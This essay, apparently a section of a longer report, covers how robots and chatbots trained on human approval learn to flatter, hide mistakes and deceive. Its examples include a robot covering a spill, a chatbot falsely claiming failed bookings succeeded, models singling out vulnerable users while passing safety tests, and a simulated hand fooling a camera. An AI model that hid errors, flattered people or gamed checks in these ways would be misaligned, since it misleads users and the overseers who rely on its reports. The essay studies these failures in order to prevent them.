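|---|---|---|
| "Mm-hm" | Carry on | Carry on |
| "What time is it?" | Stop and answer | Carry on |
| "The blue one" | Stop and acknowledge | Change target |
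| "Stop!" | Stop | Halt safely |

A reward that covers only speech would treat the last three remarks alike, as interruptions. How the arm should respond also depends on what it is doing. The robot can stop speaking mid-word, but if its arm is carrying hot coffee, it may need to put the cup down before the arm stops.

The robot also has to time its words to its movements. "I'll take the red one" is useful if the owner hears it before the hand closes and can still object. A preference pair about timing would therefore have to include the position of the arm as well as the words, and a judge would need both. The reward model in *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (2026) assesses content and turn-taking from separate recordings of the two speakers, but sound alone can't show whether the robot spoke before or after it grasped the cup.

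Wu and colleagues' method of making preference pairs would be harder to use for movement. A synthesiser can produce a better sentence at any moment in a recorded conversation, but a better way of reaching for a cup would also change what the robot's cameras see and where the cup ends up. Designers could rewrite short movements, as OLAF does, or simulate the alternative. They would also need conversations recorded around moving robots. In telephone calls, which supplied some of Ohashi and colleagues' training clips, a long silence often means that somebody has failed to answer, but an owner who goes quiet in a kitchen may be watching the robot's arm.

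## What goes wrong when the robot is rewarded by the person it is talking to?

A robot that learns from its owner's approval can get more of it by working better or by changing what the owner sees, believes or feels about the work. Training reinforces both, because it makes whatever the robot did before a "good" more likely. Conversation adds to the problem, since the owner often hears the robot's account of the work just before judging it.

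### A spill behind the counter

Suppose the kitchen robot spills some coffee behind the counter while its owner is in the next room. It can report the spill, or cover it with a mat and deliver the cup without mentioning it. Suppose also that a clean delivery is worth 10 to the owner, a spill that somebody wipes up at once is worth 4, and a hidden spill is worth −2, because someone may slip on it. The owner rewards the robot according to how well they think the delivery went.

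If the robot reports the spill, it gets 4. If it hides the spill, the owner sees only a cup of coffee and has to guess. With p as the probability that the owner gives to a hidden spill, the reward is

(1 − p) × 10 + p × (−2) = 10 − 12p

Hiding a spill earns the robot more reward than reporting it unless the owner thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance of a hidden spill. At 10 per cent, the robot gets a reward of 8.8 for hiding the spill and 4 for reporting it. The robot can learn to hide spills without any intention to deceive, because if it covers one by accident during exploration, the higher reward makes it more likely to do so again.

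Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this kind of situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, using the example of an AI assistant that installs software while a person reads its log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so a failed installation looks the same in the log as one it never attempted. In simulations with an artificial judge, the assistant stopped hiding errors once the judge's suspicion reached exactly the threshold the theory predicted.

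Lang and colleagues also proved a more general result for cases where the same events always look the same to the judge. If the policy that earns the most approval isn't truly the best, it must have at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, in which the policy gains by making the judge overestimate its work. The other is overjustification, in which it does worse work to avoid being underestimated. DPO has the same problem because it learns from the same judgements.

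Suspicion is a poor remedy for hidden spills because it can lead to overjustification, where the robot proves it did well at the owner's expense. If the owner thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of a hidden spill, even a clean, silent delivery gets a reward of only 2.8. A robot that makes the owner get up and inspect the dry floor might get 7, although the owner would have been better off with the quiet delivery.

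Owners don't know exactly how a robot behaves, least of all while its policy is still changing. An owner who did could reward it correctly on average. Suppose the robot spills one cup in ten. This owner would give every delivery 8.8 if the robot always hid its spills, but an average of 9.4 if it always reported them, so the robot would get more reward by reporting.

Lang and colleagues assume that the judge's information depends only on the state of the world. Their analysis therefore leaves out an advantage of a talking robot, which can lower the owner's suspicion directly by saying "All done, nothing spilled."

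### How chatbots learned to please their users

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One of the changes was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, the case doesn't show how much harm the ratings did on their own.

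The same kind of approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. Its standard tests looked good, though none measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in a small trial liked it.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used a simulation to isolate the effect of ratings. Language models played users who held typed conversations with a chatbot and rated it. Between rounds, the researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings with a method that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation, not preference pairs.

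One of their tasks closely resembles the hidden spill. The chatbot tried to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned the error. With training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it hadn't tried yet, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

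In another task, users described temptations such as drug use. Some gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them, so it learned to do this. When only 2 per cent of users rated it this way, it learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It then scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When the researchers let a trained chatbot reason before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, so asking a robot to explain itself may not reveal the problem.

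Williams and colleagues chose the situations and the rating habits, and describe some of the feedback as unrealistic. Their experiments therefore show what training can do when some users reward harmful behaviour, but not how common such users are.

### How real people rate flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that real people reward flattery. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives in a typed chat with a model that either affirmed what they had done or didn't. Those who talked with the affirming model ended up about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Across this and two related experiments, people rated affirming replies as better and trusted the affirming model more. Whether the model wrote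 in a warmer or more neutral style made no significant difference to people's judgements or willingness to make amends.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports on more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A language model flagged conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, and these received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when people seemed to regret something they had done or a judgment they had made. But people can only mark down a harm they have noticed, and ratings were above average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief.

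Ordinary preference training may not be the main cause of flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' flattery scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. A robot built on such a model may therefore flatter its owner before the owner has given it any feedback.

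Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found only a weak preference for agreement in three collections of human judgements, often strongest where the user was right. The preference also depended on who was judging and how. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, voters on a public website chose the more agreeable reply more often, by 23 percentage points, while annotators in five countries chose the less agreeable one slightly more often.

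Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, gave public reward models answers to questions in which the user suggested something false. For 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected them. The researchers conjecture that this bias is worst when the same person asks the question and rates the answer, because the rater may hold the same false belief. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, a household robot may face a stronger bias than these results suggest, for example when its owner wrongly says the milk is still fresh and then rates its reply.

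Shapira and colleagues also show that training increases agreement most when the model was undecided before training. If the model rarely agreed with mistaken users to begin with, the drift penalty limits how much more often training can make it agree with them. Good knowledge therefore gives some protection against flattery, but a robot has little knowledge of much of what happens in a home.

Memory can add to the problem even without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inserting a user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A robot's notes about its owner, such as which cup they prefer, could have a similar effect.

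### What carries over to robots

None of these experiments used a robot or spoken feedback. The incentive to hide mistakes should still carry over to robots, because Lang and colleagues' argument applies equally to a failed installation and a puddle behind a counter. They also mention an early example from 2017, in which a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, making evaluators think it was grasping the object.

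Flattery will probably carry over to a robot too if its words come from a language model. It is less clear whether a robot would learn to single out vulnerable people. Williams and colleagues' experiments started from 128,000 different situations, far more than one household could provide. A manufacturer that pooled feedback from many homes might collect enough, though.

Robots also differ in ways these studies didn't test. The owner may later find a puddle that the robot lied about, which makes lying riskier. But a robot can see and hear its owner, so it could learn to ask "Was that all right?" just after they laugh. If it treats a sigh as a negative reward, it might learn to cheer the owner up instead of fixing whatever caused the sigh. Even an honest robot would receive a distorted reward, since people tend to praise more than they criticise and sometimes report success when a task is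 incomplete.

### Whose approval counts?

The robot also has to decide whose approval to learn from. Baraka and colleagues expect robots in homes to meet several teachers who may contradict each other. If one adult prefers the red cup and the other the blue one, the robot can learn a separate preference for each person. Separate preferences don't settle whether it should vacuum at seven in the morning, because everyone in the house hears it.

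Learning each person's preferences separately leaves less feedback about each person, and it can also hide problems. Williams and colleagues compare personalisation that goes wrong to a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. For example, a robot that has learned to encourage one person's drinking may behave well when anyone else is watching.

Pooling everyone's rewards would give the robot a single answer about whether to vacuum. Suppose one adult says "good" on 30 mornings and the other says "no" on 10. The average reward is +0.5, so the robot keeps vacuuming, mainly because one person speaks more often. Giving each person equal weight brings the average to 0, but doesn't account for how much each person cares. The second adult, for example, may work nights and badly need the sleep.

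Asking people to compare options doesn't solve this, because the Bradley–Terry formula infers a large difference in reward when someone always makes the same choice and a small one when they waver. The difference reflects how consistent people are, not how much the outcome matters to them, so adding two people's rewards can give too much influence to the one with firm but trivial preferences.

The third option is to give people different permissions to teach the robot. Baraka and colleagues describe a robot that asks the grandfather about cooking and the mother about the car, because each gives the best advice on that subject. But knowing how to cook doesn't entitle the grandfather to decide what everyone eats. Someone also has to grant the permissions, and that person can abuse this power, for instance by teaching the robot to ignore an elderly parent's requests.

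A designer could combine these options by separating what a voice may ask for now from what it may teach for later:

| Who is speaking | What the robot does now | What it may learn |
|---|---|---|
| An adult in the household | Follows safe requests | That person's preferences; changes to shared routines only if the others agree |
| A child | Follows requests from a limited list | Harmless preferences, such as a favourite cup |
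| A visitor | Follows simple requests | Nothing that lasts beyond the visit |
| The television | Stops if it hears "stop" | Nothing |

The robot should obey "stop" from anyone, since stopping by mistake usually does little harm. Rewards need more care, because a child who says "good" whenever the robot fetches biscuits could otherwise teach it to fetch biscuits all day. The rule about shared routines also has a drawback, because one stubborn person can block a change that everybody else wants.

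Voice recognition alone can't easily exclude the television. Suppose the owner says "good" or "no" 20 times a day, and people on television say such words 400 times. If the robot recognises the owner's voice 95 per cent of the time and mistakes another voice for the owner's 5 per cent of the time, it accepts 19 remarks from the owner and 20 from the television. More than half of its feedback would come from strangers who can't see it. The robot would also have to check where the sound came from and whether the owner was facing the robot. Even then, the owner might be talking to somebody else, which the full-duplex model tested by Zhou and colleagues handled badly.

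### What no remark should change

Some behaviour shouldn't depend on anyone's approval. Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of −10 for carrying hot oil past a toddler, and each "good" adds 1. Saying "good" eleven times would then outweigh the penalty, and a larger penalty would only raise the amount of praise required. A written rule that the robot checks before every action, like the one for "Never put that cup in the microwave", avoids this problem because praise can't override it.

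Baraka and colleagues propose a similar safeguard, which they call a safety "ground truth". It should block dangerous behaviour whether the person teaching the robot has made a mistake or means harm. After a mistake, the robot could also explain the danger, so that the person becomes a better teacher. As a warning, they cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was producing hateful messages within 16 hours.

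A fixed rule works only as well as the robot can tell when it applies. To follow a rule that forbids hot oil near a toddler, the robot must recognise both the oil and the toddler, even when a table hides the child. Broad rules are easier to check but get in the way of useful work. For example, banning a robot from holding knives prevents it from hurting anyone with one, but also from chopping vegetables.

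Anyone could still tighten the robot's limits by speaking to it. If someone says "Don't come near me with that", the robot can obey at once, but loosening a limit would require an authorised person to confirm it outside the conversation. Restrictions added by children and visitors should expire, because the robot might soon be unable to do much if they were permanent.

The protected rules should also cover how the robot reports its own mistakes. Otherwise, if its owner sighs each time it reports a spill, the robot will learn to stop reporting them. The rules should limit this reporting too, or the robot will interrupt people to mention trivial spills.

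Even with good rules, it is unclear who is responsible for what a robot learns. Baraka and colleagues point out that engineers and users both shape the behaviour of a robot that learns from people, and that a correct design and a reasonable way of teaching can still cause harm if they don't match. Responsibility is harder to assign if robots share skills online, because a careless lesson in one kitchen could then affect many others.

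### Recording at home

A robot that learns from speech has to be listening before anyone gives feedback, because when the owner says "no", it needs a record of the preceding seconds to work out what the owner meant. It could keep only the last ten seconds of sound and video, and overwrite them unless it hears a remark addressed to it. That would limit what it stores, but the microphone would still pick up private conversations, including those of visitors who never agreed to take part.

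Feedback can also change how long a company keeps a recording. *Who's in Charge?* used rated Claude conversations for its historical analysis because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. If a household robot worked the same way, someone who said "good" might unknowingly cause the company to keep the recording of that moment for longer. The robot should tell people this and let them give feedback without donating the recording.

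Processing speech inside the robot avoids sending it to a company, and storing only "the owner prefers the blue cup" reveals less than storing the conversation. But if the robot misheard, nobody can check the audio to find out why. Restricting who can teach the robot helps protect a household from bad teaching, but recognising the speaker requires a stored voice profile, which is also private data.

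Lessons are easiest to delete when the robot stores them as written notes, because the owner can read "prefers the blue cup" and remove it. Once a remark has changed a network's weights, deleting the recording doesn't undo the change. The company would have to restore an older copy of the policy or retrain it without that remark, so the household would probably lose later improvements or have to wait.

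### Making honesty pay

One way to discourage hidden spills is to wait before rating the robot. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced a plan to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. In the kitchen, the owner could rate the day's deliveries in the evening. Suppose they give 10 if they have found nothing wrong, 4 for a reported spill and −2 for a hidden spill they discover. Reporting a spill then earns a higher rating on average than hiding it only if the owner finds more than half of the hidden spills. If they give −20 for a hidden spill, finding more than a fifth is enough.

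Delayed ratings would work best for damage that soon becomes visible. They do little about false beliefs that the owner never discovers, and Claude's users gave above-average ratings in such cases. An evening rating also covers many actions, which makes credit assignment harder, and the robot has all day to improve the owner's mood before it is rated.

Outside judges' ratings don't depend on the owner's mood. The robot also has fewer chances to learn the personal weaknesses of a judge it never talks with. At best, such a judge can catch obvious harm that the owner approves of. But outsiders can't tell which cup the owner likes, and sending them recordings from the kitchen reduces privacy.

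Williams and colleagues tested using language models as outside judges to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75 per cent of the total, wasn't very effective either. A judge's instructions can also introduce a bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with automated judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models whose judges were instructed to play those values down.

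Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. If agreement earns 0.8 more than correction, a penalty of 0.8 cancels the difference and keeps agreement at its level before training. But the robot must be able to identify the belief as false, and the model may learn to exploit any errors in the program that detects agreement. The penalty also doesn't remove flattery the model learned before this training, which accounted for most of the flattery in Yang and colleagues' tests.

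A more direct way to deal with the hidden spill is to check the floor. If a fixed camera above the counter determines the reward, the robot gains nothing by keeping quiet about a mistake. Checking outcomes is most useful when success is easy to measure, such as whether the cup arrived full. It fails if the robot can influence the check, as the simulated hand did by blocking the camera's view. The robot might also fool the kitchen camera by putting a mat over the puddle. Sensors also can't measure whether the robot's joke was funny or its advice tactless.

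Lang and colleagues studied another option, keeping the human judge but accounting for what that person couldn't see. In three of four small simulated tests, this changed the learned policy from a bad one to the best possible. But the method requires knowing what the judge believes, and in some situations even perfect knowledge of those beliefs leaves more than one possible reward.

Finally, the robot could wait for someone to review a lasting change before making it. If told "the blue one," it would bring the blue cup at once, but later ask, "Should I always bring you the blue cup?" This works best for changes that can be described in a sentence, because an owner can't inspect new network weights. The owner may also approve a flattering change for the same reason they rewarded the behavior behind it.

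Before installing an update to the robot's weights, the manufacturer could compare the new policy with the old one. The GPT-4o case shows that reviewers need tests for flattery and the authority to stop a popular update. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when users' ratings are good. The robot's testers could stage a spill with nobody looking and check whether the robot reports it. They would have to repeat the test with the owner's voice and stored profile, because a robot that is honest with strangers may have learned that this owner prefers not to hear about accidents.
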